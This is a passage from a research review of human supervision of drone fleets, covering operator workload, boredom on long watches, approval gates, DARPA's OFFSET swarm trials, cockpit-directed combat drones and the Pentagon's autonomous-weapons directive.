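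*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to the work of supervising a fleet. Its software advised operators on which problems to deal with, and they followed most of the advice. They believed they could manage 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.039), but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. Both figures are the operators' own estimates, not counts of drones they managed successfully. Operators preferred to handle the alerts the software recommended, which helps if it picks the right ones but could leave an important problem unattended if it does not.

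None of these studies reports how often operators rejected wrong advice, so they do not yet change the conclusions from the plan-choice experiments. That rate matters more with language models because they can give a fluent reason for a bad plan, whereas the supporting information in Mercado's experiment was always accurate. *UAV-SwarmAgent* describes a planned user study that will measure error detection as well as workload and planning time. To be useful for approval gates, the study would need to include plans based on a misread instruction but presented with a convincing explanation.

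## Long watches: supervision when little happens

Most of the missions described so far lasted ten to thirty minutes, and operators rarely went long without something to do. Real watches are longer, with less to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, an MIT master's thesis (Hart, 2010), puts a drone pilot's average shift at eight hours in the US Army and twelve in the Air Force. It also cites a study in which 92% of Predator pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

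A short trial can end before boredom has much effect. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Among those with less reliable software, accuracy at a weapon task stayed fairly stable for 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour.

Since utilization leaves out monitoring, which is nearly all of a quiet watch, researchers also have to find out where the operator is looking.

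### Four hours and four targets

Hart used a slowed-down version of OPS-USERS. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, compared with a couple of minutes in the earlier experiment. The simulator had only four targets and made one available each hour so that nobody could find them all early. It prompted operators to replan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

Three people at a time worked in the same room on separate missions. Each had a spare screen with internet access, and they could talk, eat, read or use their phones while cameras recorded them. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left usable data for only 30, aged 19 to 32. About 43% of participants had military experience.

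The mission required an average of 1.87% of the operators' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They were busy for 11.4%, or about 27 minutes, because they also created extra search tasks, replanned without a prompt and went back to edit targets.

Hart found from the videos that operators gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time. For another 22% they watched the screen while doing something else, such as eating. They were distracted for the remaining 44%, mostly by things like reading, e-mail and their phones. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports that operators generally reacted faster to the system's prompts and messages over the four hours. Practice may have made up for some of the lost attention,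 at least for events that came with an alert.

More frequent prompts did not keep operators busier overall (p = 0.935). Hart concludes that people with little to do create work until they reach a comfortable level. However, the more frequent prompts required very little extra work. Operators prompted every ten minutes had to be busy for 2.41% of the mission and those prompted every thirty minutes for 1.58%, a difference of about two minutes in four hours. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a much larger number of approvals.

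Hart also concludes that performance does not necessarily collapse when workload is low. More than a third of the operators destroyed both hostile targets, whereas nobody in the ten-minute missions had destroyed all five, although destroying two targets in four hours is a very different task from destroying five in ten minutes. The spread of results is more worrying, since five of the 30 operators destroyed neither target.

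### How the best operators divided their attention

Hart ranked operators by how many targets they found and destroyed and how quickly. These were the top five.

| Rank | Full attention | Divided attention | Distracted | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% | 7% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% | 13% |

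The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience who did not play video games. The runner-up scored almost as well despite debating politics with another participant for about two hours, during which he turned back to his mission about 42 times an hour. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

The experiment cannot support MIT News's report that operators were less bored and performed better "with a little distraction", because every participant had distractions available. The eight best operators were distracted 41% of the time on average, close to the 44% for the whole group. They gave the mission their full attention more of the time (42% compared with 34%), but across all participants the correlation between full attention and performance was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

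The runner-up's strategy also depended on the slow pace. Turning back to look 42 times an hour, or about once every 86 seconds, is often enough when a vehicle needs an hour to cross the map. But if the software acted after a thirty-second veto period, as it did at MAUVE's super active level, brief and evenly spaced looks would miss about two in three veto periods entirely, and the operator would need an alert to object in time.

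Operators with higher utilization found and destroyed targets more effectively, but each extra percentage point of utilization was associated with a drop of about 0.64 points in the share of time that the vehicles tracked known targets. Hart suggests that the operators' interventions delayed the planner's tracking assignments. Busier operators also answered the command centre's questions less accurately (r = −0.498). These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to treat activity as proof of awareness.

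### Two hours of management by consent

Participants in Wohleber's experiment had more to do than Hart's, with about two small tasks a minute, but still rated their workload low, at 32 to 40 out of 100. In the weapon task, the software marked the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Participants had twenty seconds to confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The recommendations were right about 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

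By the end, participants felt much less engaged. After 45 minutes they let more images expire without opening them. Accuracy on the weapon task recovered in the last fifteen minutes, perhaps because participants could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. Real crews also know when their shift ends, so operators may be least reliable somewhere in the middle of a shift.

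Participants confirmed the software's weapon recommendations less often as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired participants to agree with it more. Wohleber et al. suggest that participants increasingly ignored the software's advice because judging it was an extra task.

This is some of the best evidence that operators asked for consent do not quickly start clicking automatically. But even the better software was wrong more than one time in eight, so its errors regularly reminded participants not to trust it. An operator whose planner makes one mistake a month would not get such regular reminders.

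The unopened images matter for the choice between consent and veto, because a strike recommendation that the operator never reads would go ahead under veto but not under consent. If neglect rises during a long watch, a veto arrangement that seemed safe in a twenty-minute trial will become less safe.

### Alerts that operators can feel

An operator who is reading or talking to a colleague will miss a warning that appears only on the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether a vibrating vest could convey a hazard's direction.

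The 18 participants were postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University in Britain. Each monitored a simulated self-driving road vehicle in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, a sound signalled a hazard, and up to three other vehicles or drones converged from different directions. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, then reported how many had approached, where they came from and in what order.

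In the visual condition, participants watched four camera views. In the touch condition, the screens were off and they relied on the vest. A vibration on the back gave the hazard's horizontal direction, and in the drone trials a second vibration on the chest or abdomen meant the hazard was above or below. The combined condition used the cameras and the vest. Everyone completed three trials in each of the six conditions and rated their awareness and workload after each trial.

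| Vehicle | Measure | Visual | Touch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicle | Awareness | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Road vehicle | Workload | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Awareness | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Drone | Workload | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Awareness was significantly higher with touch alerts alone (p = 0.007) and with the combined alerts (p = 0.004) than with visual alerts alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three alert types (p = 0.460), although a study of this size could have missed a small increase. Monitoring the drone produced lower awareness and higher workload than monitoring the road vehicle, probably in part because hazards could come from 14 positions at three altitudes instead of eight on the ground.

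The awareness scores combine participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that this scale is more closely related to confidence than to knowledge, and they did not report how accurately participants located the hazards. Someone who receives three clear vibrations with the screens off may feel well informed because there is nothing else to take in. Only the combined alerts scored significantly better than vision on the ratings of understanding alone (p = 0.009).

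The study was not specifically military, and its task covers only a small part of supervising a fleet. Participants watched one vehicle at a time and could not intervene. An operator with four drones would also need to know which drone was in danger, but the vest's direction code is designed for a single vehicle. The trials also did not test a long watch. Each hazard came within seconds and was announced by a sound, so the results don't show whether operators would still respond to the vest after six quiet hours. They do suggest that touch can help an operator locate a hazard after an alert, which would be useful to someone who has just looked up from a phone.

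### Would extra approvals keep operators alert?

If operators stop paying attention when they have nothing to do, a designer could require their approval more often to return their attention to the mission. But operators may then learn to approve the needless requests without reading them.

Evidence that extra work helps comes partly from railways, where drivers also spend long periods monitoring. In *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, Robinson, Waters and colleagues (2015) had ten people drive a train simulator twice, once with an experimenter asking them questions about the task at fixed intervals. With the questions, participants became sleepy later and felt more alert, but also reported more workload. Their speed control and responses to critical events did not measurably improve. The researchers note that the training simulator recorded reaction times only coarsely and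 that motivated drivers may have compensated for their boredom in both drives.

There is less evidence for prompting operators to pay attention without giving them a reason. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to reproduce the runner-up's habit of switching attention. Nine MIT students each flew two four-hour OPS-USERS missions, one of them with chimes that became more and less frequent in cycles. The chimes did not significantly change performance or attention, and some participants did not understand why the chimes sounded when they were already working.

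These students were distracted only 12% of the time, so the chimes had little to correct. The most distracted participant paid more attention when there were more chimes, and he scored above the group's average in that session. But he scored higher in his session without chimes, which came second, when he had the benefit of practice. One person's results cannot separate the effect of the chimes from the effect of practice.

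Railways also provide the clearest example of approval becoming a reflex. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) describes an Italian study of a driver who missed a stop signal despite a warning that required a button press. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button, ready to silence the warning, and pressed it without looking at the display. The Italian researchers blamed warnings that were usually uninformative or inaccurate.

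US locomotives have an "alerter" that stops the train unless the driver responds or operates the controls from time to time. The trade magazine ISHN reports that federal accident investigators found drivers can reset its timer with actions that do not necessarily show they are engaged. Similarly, a log of approvals does not necessarily show that an operator was paying attention.

Such habits do not always develop, or at least not quickly. Ozdemir and colleagues observed nine US locomotive drivers in a simulator for up to six hours each and found no sign that they became less responsive to alerts. Drivers who know they are being studied may behave differently from those on a familiar route, and the researchers recommend observing drivers in real locomotives.

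The difference probably depends on whether the operator's response has a visible result. Wohleber et al. describe an experiment in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a 32-minute drone mission. In a follow-up, participants could destroy the threats they detected, and the decline disappeared. An extra approval gives the operator something to do, but it seldom has such a visible result. If the operator reviews one proposal every ten minutes and the planner is right 99.9% of the time, a bad proposal would arrive about once in 21 eight-hour shifts.

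Useful mission work is a better way to fill a quiet watch than extra approval requests. Operators could choose areas for the vehicles to search, as many of Hart's participants did unprompted, or check old target labels against new intelligence. If designers do add approvals to keep operators alert, they should make them look different from weapon approvals, so that operators don't approve a strike out of a habit formed on routine requests.

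A direct test would vary the number of approvals during a long watch and count how many bad proposals operators reject. Hart varied the rate of prompts but included no bad proposals. Wohleber et al. included wrong recommendations but gave every participant the same number of decisions.

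## DARPA OFFSET: one supervisor and a swarm of 100 vehicles

Most of the operators described so far supervised about four vehicles. In OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by the US military's research agency DARPA, a single operator commanded a mixed swarm of around 100 vehicles. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes a future in which small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots. The programme aimed for swarms of up to 250 vehicles.

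### Exercises in training towns

The field exercises took place at military training sites built to resemble towns. DARPA's *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) names Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN as the two teams building complete swarm systems. The workload study covers the Raytheon team, whose swarm had up to 85 real vehicles at the third exercise and up to 183 at the sixth, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

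*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists the vehicles as 139 small drones and 44 ground robots, all inexpensive commercial models. The vehicles searched the town for printed tags that represented hostile fighters, explosives, civilians and clues to the location of an important target. Some tags had radio beacons that could "neutralize" a vehicle. A neutralized drone flew back to the launch area and waited for a team member to come and revive it with a device. Team members also changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

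### Orders for groups

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the operator controlled the swarm using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The headset showed the town as a three-dimensional model, which the operator could turn, enlarge and reach into with the controllers.

Before each shift, the team wrote a mission plan made up of tactics, such as surveying a building or patrolling a road. The operator released the plan in stages by pressing virtual red buttons with raised covers. One button might start all the surveys in one part of the town. The drones then took off, found their own routes, did the surveys and flew home without further orders.

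The operator could also add tactics during the mission. Surveying a building took as few as two clicks, one to choose the building and one to send the request. The software then picked five suitable drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. These tactics are a narrower version of the plays in IMPACT, but in the two-click version the operator did not review the software's choice of vehicles. The operator could instead select vehicles one by one, which took longer.

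### Two operators and twelve shifts

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They collected workload data from two operators over twelve shifts at the final exercise. Rain forced four shifts into a hotel conference room, where the operators used only simulated vehicles. The other eight took place at Fort Campbell.

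The operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. An algorithm estimated cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload from these signals, using neural networks trained on an earlier laboratory task in which one person supervised one aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker to measure the fifth kind, visual workload, so the researchers used an average value from a model of that earlier task.

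The algorithm gave the five kinds equal weight and produced an overall estimate every five seconds:

overall workload = 100 × (measured part + average values for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The model's highest overall value is 70.4. The researchers classed estimates of 60 or more as overload and estimates of 25 or less as underload.

Much of the input was missing. Speech data were unavailable for half of the shifts. The noise meter cut out repeatedly, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. The gap in visual workload is the most serious, because supervising a swarm in virtual reality is largely visual. One operator judged that vision contributed 35% of their workload, more than anything else. Because the workload estimate used a fixed value for vision, a confusing scene could raise it only through effects on heart rate, speech and other measures.

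The operators were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 workload estimates, or 3.1%. (Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates.) Each estimate covered five seconds, so the overload totaled about half an hour out of 17 hours. It occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

There was no underload. The lowest estimate was 28.7, though the fixed value for vision may have helped keep it above 25. The shifts were also busy and lasted at most three and a half hours, so they provide little evidence about the quiet watches during which operators lose interest.

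### What caused the overload

The shift with the most overload estimates, 127, was on 16 November, when the team demonstrated the swarm to distinguished visitors. The operator loaded a plan with eight tactics and launched it within seconds, with 91 real vehicles ready. Many of them blocked one another. Their satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, and a drone without a clear route had to hover while it looked for one.

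Normally the operator would have given the vehicles time to sort this out. A new order can disrupt vehicles that are still adjusting to the previous one, so leaving a swarm alone can help, a benefit Walker and colleagues call "neglect benevolence". With visitors watching, the operator intervened early and sent one order after another. Overload made up 16% of the workload estimates while the visitors were there and 5% afterwards.

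Stress probably explains some of the estimated overload. The operator rated their stress at the top of the scale shortly before the start, and the algorithm sometimes estimated physical overload when the operator was hardly moving. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue can raise heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm uses to estimate physical workload. But stress is a less convincing explanation for the longest overload of that shift, which came after the visitors had left, while the operator was trying to work out which vehicles were still active, which were neutralized and which needed batteries.

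The next day's shift suggests that the number of vehicles was not the main problem. The longest overload of the exercise occurred while the communications network was failing and the operator was struggling to command a group of 30 simulated vehicles. About half an hour later, the same operator had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tactics, and estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range. Simulated vehicles could not block each other, which may have helped, but they were not always easy to supervise. The shift with the highest average workload and the largest share of overload (9%) was in the conference room, with only 26 simulated vehicles.

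Both operators likewise said that picking individual vehicles added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles because it mixed real and simulated drones in the same tactic. The operator then had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real drone near the safety crew. The operator also described "flying blind" at another point, when position data arrived at least half a minute late.

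Adams says in the Mobility Engineering Technology article *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the operators crossed the overload threshold "just for a few minutes at a time". A few minutes is a small part of a shift but a long time for a drone that can fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

### What "one person" and "100 vehicles" mean

On 16 November, the operator deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total passed 100, reaching 103, only with simulated vehicles that the team added after the visitors left. These are counts of the different vehicles used, so fewer were active at any one moment.

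Walker and colleagues give a higher figure of 226 vehicles under one operator, but that includes vehicles without a task. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones. Adams and colleagues list only one shift with that many real vehicles, and it had two operators, who divided the town between them. One thought this lowered their workload, but the other found it higher, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing.

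Walker and colleagues report that many vehicles listed as idle had suffered a failure the operator did not know about. An operator who relied on the display's count of idle vehicles could therefore plan a tactic that needed more vehicles than were available.

Losing vehicles doesn't necessarily make the job easier immediately, either. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people across two studies monitored simulated swarms that changed size between episodes. Their perceived workload stayed high after a small decrease in swarm size, although their performance hardly changed. OFFSET swarms shrank and grew throughout a shift as drones returned home and rejoined.

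Only one operator gave the swarm its orders, but a colleague often told the operator which tactics to use, and others changed batteries, revived drones and watched for danger. An infantry unit would have to find people for these jobs or automate them.

Both operators had been helping to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. They knew its faults well enough to repair some during a shift. The study shows that two experts could do the job, but not how much soldiers would vary or how long they would need to train. Adams and colleagues did not measure situational awareness or compare the interface with another. They report that the operators completed their missions, but not how many mistakes the operators made when overloaded.

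### Approving a group

The red buttons in the mission plan are approval gates, and pressing one commits many vehicles. One operator said that using a plan took little work but caused a lot of anxiety at the start, because "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". The raised cover guards against an accidental press, but it does not help an operator who has misunderstood the plan. The operator also could not edit the plan from inside the headset.

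A calculation shows why the designers accepted this. Suppose each of 100 vehicles needs a new order every 15 minutes, about the life of one battery. Approving an order takes 10 seconds for one vehicle and 15 seconds for a group of five. A vehicle that gets stuck needs 40 seconds of individual attention. These numbers are invented, except for the battery life.

| What the operator does in 15 minutes | Time needed | Share of the operator's time |
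|---|---|---|
| Approves 100 vehicles one by one | 1,000 seconds | 111% |
| Approves 20 groups of five | 300 seconds | 33% |
| Approves 20 groups and helps 10 stuck vehicles | 700 seconds | 78% |
| Approves 20 groups and helps 20 stuck vehicles | 1,100 seconds | 122% |

The operator cannot approve each vehicle separately, even if nothing goes wrong. Approving them in groups leaves plenty of time, but only while few vehicles need help. Even if group approvals took no time, 23 stuck vehicles would be more than the operator could handle. Larger groups reduce the time spent on approvals but not the time spent helping stuck vehicles. That time depends on how reliable the vehicles are and whether the operator can ignore the ones that fail.

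Releasing several large groups at once saves the operator time on approvals but crowds the air above the launch area, and more vehicles get stuck. The team's plans reduced this risk by giving each part of the town its own button, so the operator could launch the groups in turn.

Group approval works best when it does not matter which vehicle does the job. Any drone with a suitable camera can survey a wall, so the operator loses little by not checking the software's choice. The real and simulated drones were an exception because they were not interchangeable, and the operator had to go back to choosing by hand. Attacks are a more serious exception because each target needs its own judgement. An operator who approved five attacks with one click would save time mainly by not examining four of the targets. The exercises used tags and radio signals in place of people and weapons, so they provide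 no evidence that approving attacks by group would be safe.

### What the map leaves out

A map with full details of 100 vehicles would be unreadable, so the OFFSET display grouped vehicles using the same tactic into one coloured cloud, with each vehicle shown as a small model inside it. The operator could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment and current task. A strip at the top of the view showed how many vehicles of each type were available, and a panel appeared there only when there was an event to report, such as a neutralized vehicle. Lists at the operator's sides showed the current tactics and known hazards.

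This encourages the operator to watch the groups and respond to exceptions, but it also means the designers decide in advance what counts as an exception. Hostile tags were visible at any distance, but civilian tags appeared only at very close range. That may be reasonable for a search mission, where the hazards are what stop the vehicles. But an operator about to approve an attack from an overview of the town would not see the tags for civilians, who matter most in that decision.

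The overview was also less useful later in a shift. Walker and colleagues report that operators often ended up commanding vehicles one at a time as failures mounted and the remaining targets required precise positioning. Operators issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at the final exercise, compared with 33 at the fourth. They credit a faster interface for much of the improvement in tasking, but some of the orders were attempts to free or recall vehicles, so a higher number is not always a good sign.

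### FleetScape

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent display that keeps the table-top model but lets the operator see the room around it. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset and sees a miniature city with drones flying over it. A flat map and a text list of each drone's status float nearby. Selecting a drone centres the model on it and opens its camera view. The operator can then fly it by hand or draw it a new route while the other drones continue by themselves.

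Six experienced pilots used FleetScape to inspect five simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each time. Some drones lost their satellite positioning and stopped until the pilot helped. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked about the mission and the drones. A score of 1 means every answer was right.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
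|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload, out of 10 | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

As the fleet grew, the pilots kept a fair idea of the mission but lost track of individual drones, mostly as it went from 5 to 10 drones. The average for mission progress combines an improvement in naming the buildings where drones were working (0.65 to 0.80) and a decline in counting the buildings with finished surfaces (0.85 to 0.58). Naming the buildings may get easier with more drones, since "all of them" is more likely to be right.

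The drop in points covered per drone is weaker evidence of overload than it looks, because the drones had nearly run out of points to inspect. There were only 532, so if each counted once, 15 drones could have averaged at most 35.5 each. They covered about 480 in total.

With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped improving routes and dealt with alerts. Two pilots suggested putting drones into groups, such as one group per building, and monitoring and controlling each group as a unit. One licensed pilot called five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues had estimated a fan-out (the number of drones one person can control) of 10.6 from earlier trials, in which operators needed about 38 seconds to take over a drone by hand and about 51 to replan its route. They treat 10.6 as an upper bound because real flights would bring delays and more errors.

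This is far below 100, but the two studies measured different things. FleetScape's pilots had to rescue each stopped drone and answer questions about it. OFFSET's operators could let a neutralized drone fly home and leave it to people in the launch area, and nobody tested what the operators knew about each vehicle. If Adams and colleagues had asked them how many drones had stopped and why, they might have answered no better than the pilots with 15 drones.

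Xu and colleagues did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so the results do not show whether the miniature city helped. They also did not test real flights, long watches, or emergency and military missions. With only six pilots, the differences between fleet sizes are tentative. Pilots asked for groups after trying to manage without them, and grouping would probably help, but the study did not test it.

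## Approval and workload in systems being built in 2026

The US Air Force is building drones, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), for fighter pilots to direct. Unlike the operators in OFFSET and FleetScape, these pilots have their own aircraft to fly. The Pentagon is also developing the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

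Two designs are in production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), the Air Force wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to direct them from the air.

An F-22 pilot has directed an FQ-44 drone in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who gave the drone "high-level directives". That suggests the pilot sets the drone's mission and leaves the flying to its software. But a drone ordered to search an area might ask before each change of route, change it unless the pilot objects, or change it and report afterwards. These are levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale,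 and the pilot would have far more to answer at level 5 than at level 7.

On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was "literally overwhelming" operators. He was speaking about operators in general and gave no measurements. On CCAs, he warned that connecting all the systems could in the future end up "drowning people in the data". His speech shows that a senior acquisition officer considers the workload problem unsolved, but it is not evidence that directing a CCA has overloaded any pilot.

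The pilot's workload depends largely on how many drones each pilot will direct, which Trevithick reports is still unclear. Past proposals range from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that flying and fighting in the F-22 takes half of the pilot's time, and that each drone needs a ten-second decision every two minutes.

| Drones | Busy time, operator at a desk | Busy time, fighter pilot |
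|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 42% | 92% |
| 8 | 67% | 117% |

The pilot runs out of time at six drones, even if no two ever need a decision at once. To direct eight, the pilot would have to make each decision in less than 7.5 seconds, or each drone would have to go more than 160 seconds between decisions. Estimates from desk-based simulators therefore do not apply to a cockpit. The MIT researchers' estimate of two to four armed drones was for an operator who was not also flying an aircraft.

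Cropsey wants faster decisions and an interface as simple as a phone's, so that choosing what to attack becomes "a largely intuitive decision". A simpler display could help a pilot see which drone needs attention, as the StarVis shapes were meant to do for schedules. I'm less convinced that it would help a pilot judge a recommended target, because the pilot has to work out whether the software is right, while someone using a phone usually knows what they want it to do. The fuller display that Tatasciore and colleagues tested made students faster but did not reliably help them reject bad advice, so a pilot could also decide faster and still approve the wrong targets.

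Designers have mostly tried touchscreen tablets in the cockpit so far. Sampson (2026) reports in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* that BAE Systems has unveiled a helmet display with which it aims to turn pilots into "one-person command centers". A helmet display might save the pilot from looking down at a tablet, but the pilot would still have to make the same number of decisions about the drones.

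Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to build trust between operators and CCAs (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). More trust is not necessarily better, as Clare found with the gamers who used OPS-USERS. The same exercises could show whether pilots' trust in the drones is justified. The Air Force plans to test CCAs alongside crewed aircraft in the Emerald Flag exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Observers there could record how often pilots miss a drone's request or accept a bad recommendation.

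### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Challenge on 13 January 2026, inviting companies to demonstrate market-ready software. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) summarises the department's announcement of 19 November. The evaluation looked for software that works with many kinds of vehicle and lets operators "task, manage and understand" them.

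In the announcement, Max Strasiser, who manages the Pentagon's programme for unmanned systems, said the work was producing capabilities that "cut operator workload". Newsroom America gives no figures to support this claim, and the Pentagon plans to publish the results when the challenge is complete.

The baseline for the reduction is also unclear. Suppose five operators each look after one vehicle and are busy 30% of the time. New software halves the work per vehicle, and a commander then gives all five vehicles to one operator. The Pentagon could truthfully report that the software had cut total workload by half, even though the remaining operator is now busy 75% of the time instead of 30%.

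Another difficulty with a common interface is that the same order can have different effects on different vehicles. If an operator tells the whole fleet to hold position, a small boat may drift, a quadrotor will hover and drain its battery, and a fixed-wing drone has to circle. An operator controlling many vehicles from one console could make the same kind of mistake that the Predator B pilot in Arizona made after switching consoles.

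Understanding is the hardest of the three abilities in the evaluation to demonstrate. A company can show an audience that one operator can send ten vehicles to ten places, but to show that the operator also knows what the vehicles are doing, it has to stop the demonstration and question the operator, as Xu and colleagues did with FleetScape.

There may be little time for such tests. Strasiser is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, ten months after the memo.

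### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and must then review the directive every year. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), one aim is to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hasty revision could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths.

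In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) as pending. Any version issued since then could differ from the 2023 text.

Under the 2023 text, a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The text does not define "appropriate" or require an operator to approve every attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the earlier version did not require a human in the loop either, although many people believed it did.

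The requirements for the operator's interface are more specific. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These are sensible requirements, but a poor interface could meet them. The OPS-USERS refusal button was labelled accurately, yet operators who pressed it still removed correct information from the map. The directive also sets no limit on workload or on the number of vehicles per operator.

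It also does not set a minimum veto period. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must let the operator intervene before damage becomes unacceptable, but this is of little use if the operator does not know there is a reason to intervene. In MAUVE, drones sometimes circled for minutes before the operator noticed them.

The directive contains one conditional approval gate. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time, area and other limits must end the attack or get further input from the operator. These requests would probably come when a mission was already going wrong, and several vehicles might make them at once.

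### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous systems is separate from the one between consent and veto. At MAUVE's super active level, the software fired unless the operator vetoed it, but only at targets already in the drone's plan. If an operator had selected those targets, the system would probably count as semi-autonomous. A drone that chose its own targets would count as autonomous, even if it gave the operator thirty seconds to object and showed a similar countdown.

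An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. One selection can therefore approve a whole group of targets, even though the operator may not have looked at each vehicle. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", which can lead to dangerous oversights when weapons are deployed.

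It is less clear how the directive applies to software like the Orchestrator. The 2023 text excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover a fleet of unarmed scouts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the directive could cover orchestration software once it began choosing targets for armed drones.

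### Senior review and approval during a mission

"Approval" in the directive usually means permission to develop or field a type of weapon. This is separate from the approval an operator gives during a mission.

| | Senior review | Operator's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The operator or pilot |
| When | Before formal development and again before fielding | During the mission, often within seconds |
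| What they approve | A type of weapon and its intended use | A particular target, plan or shot |
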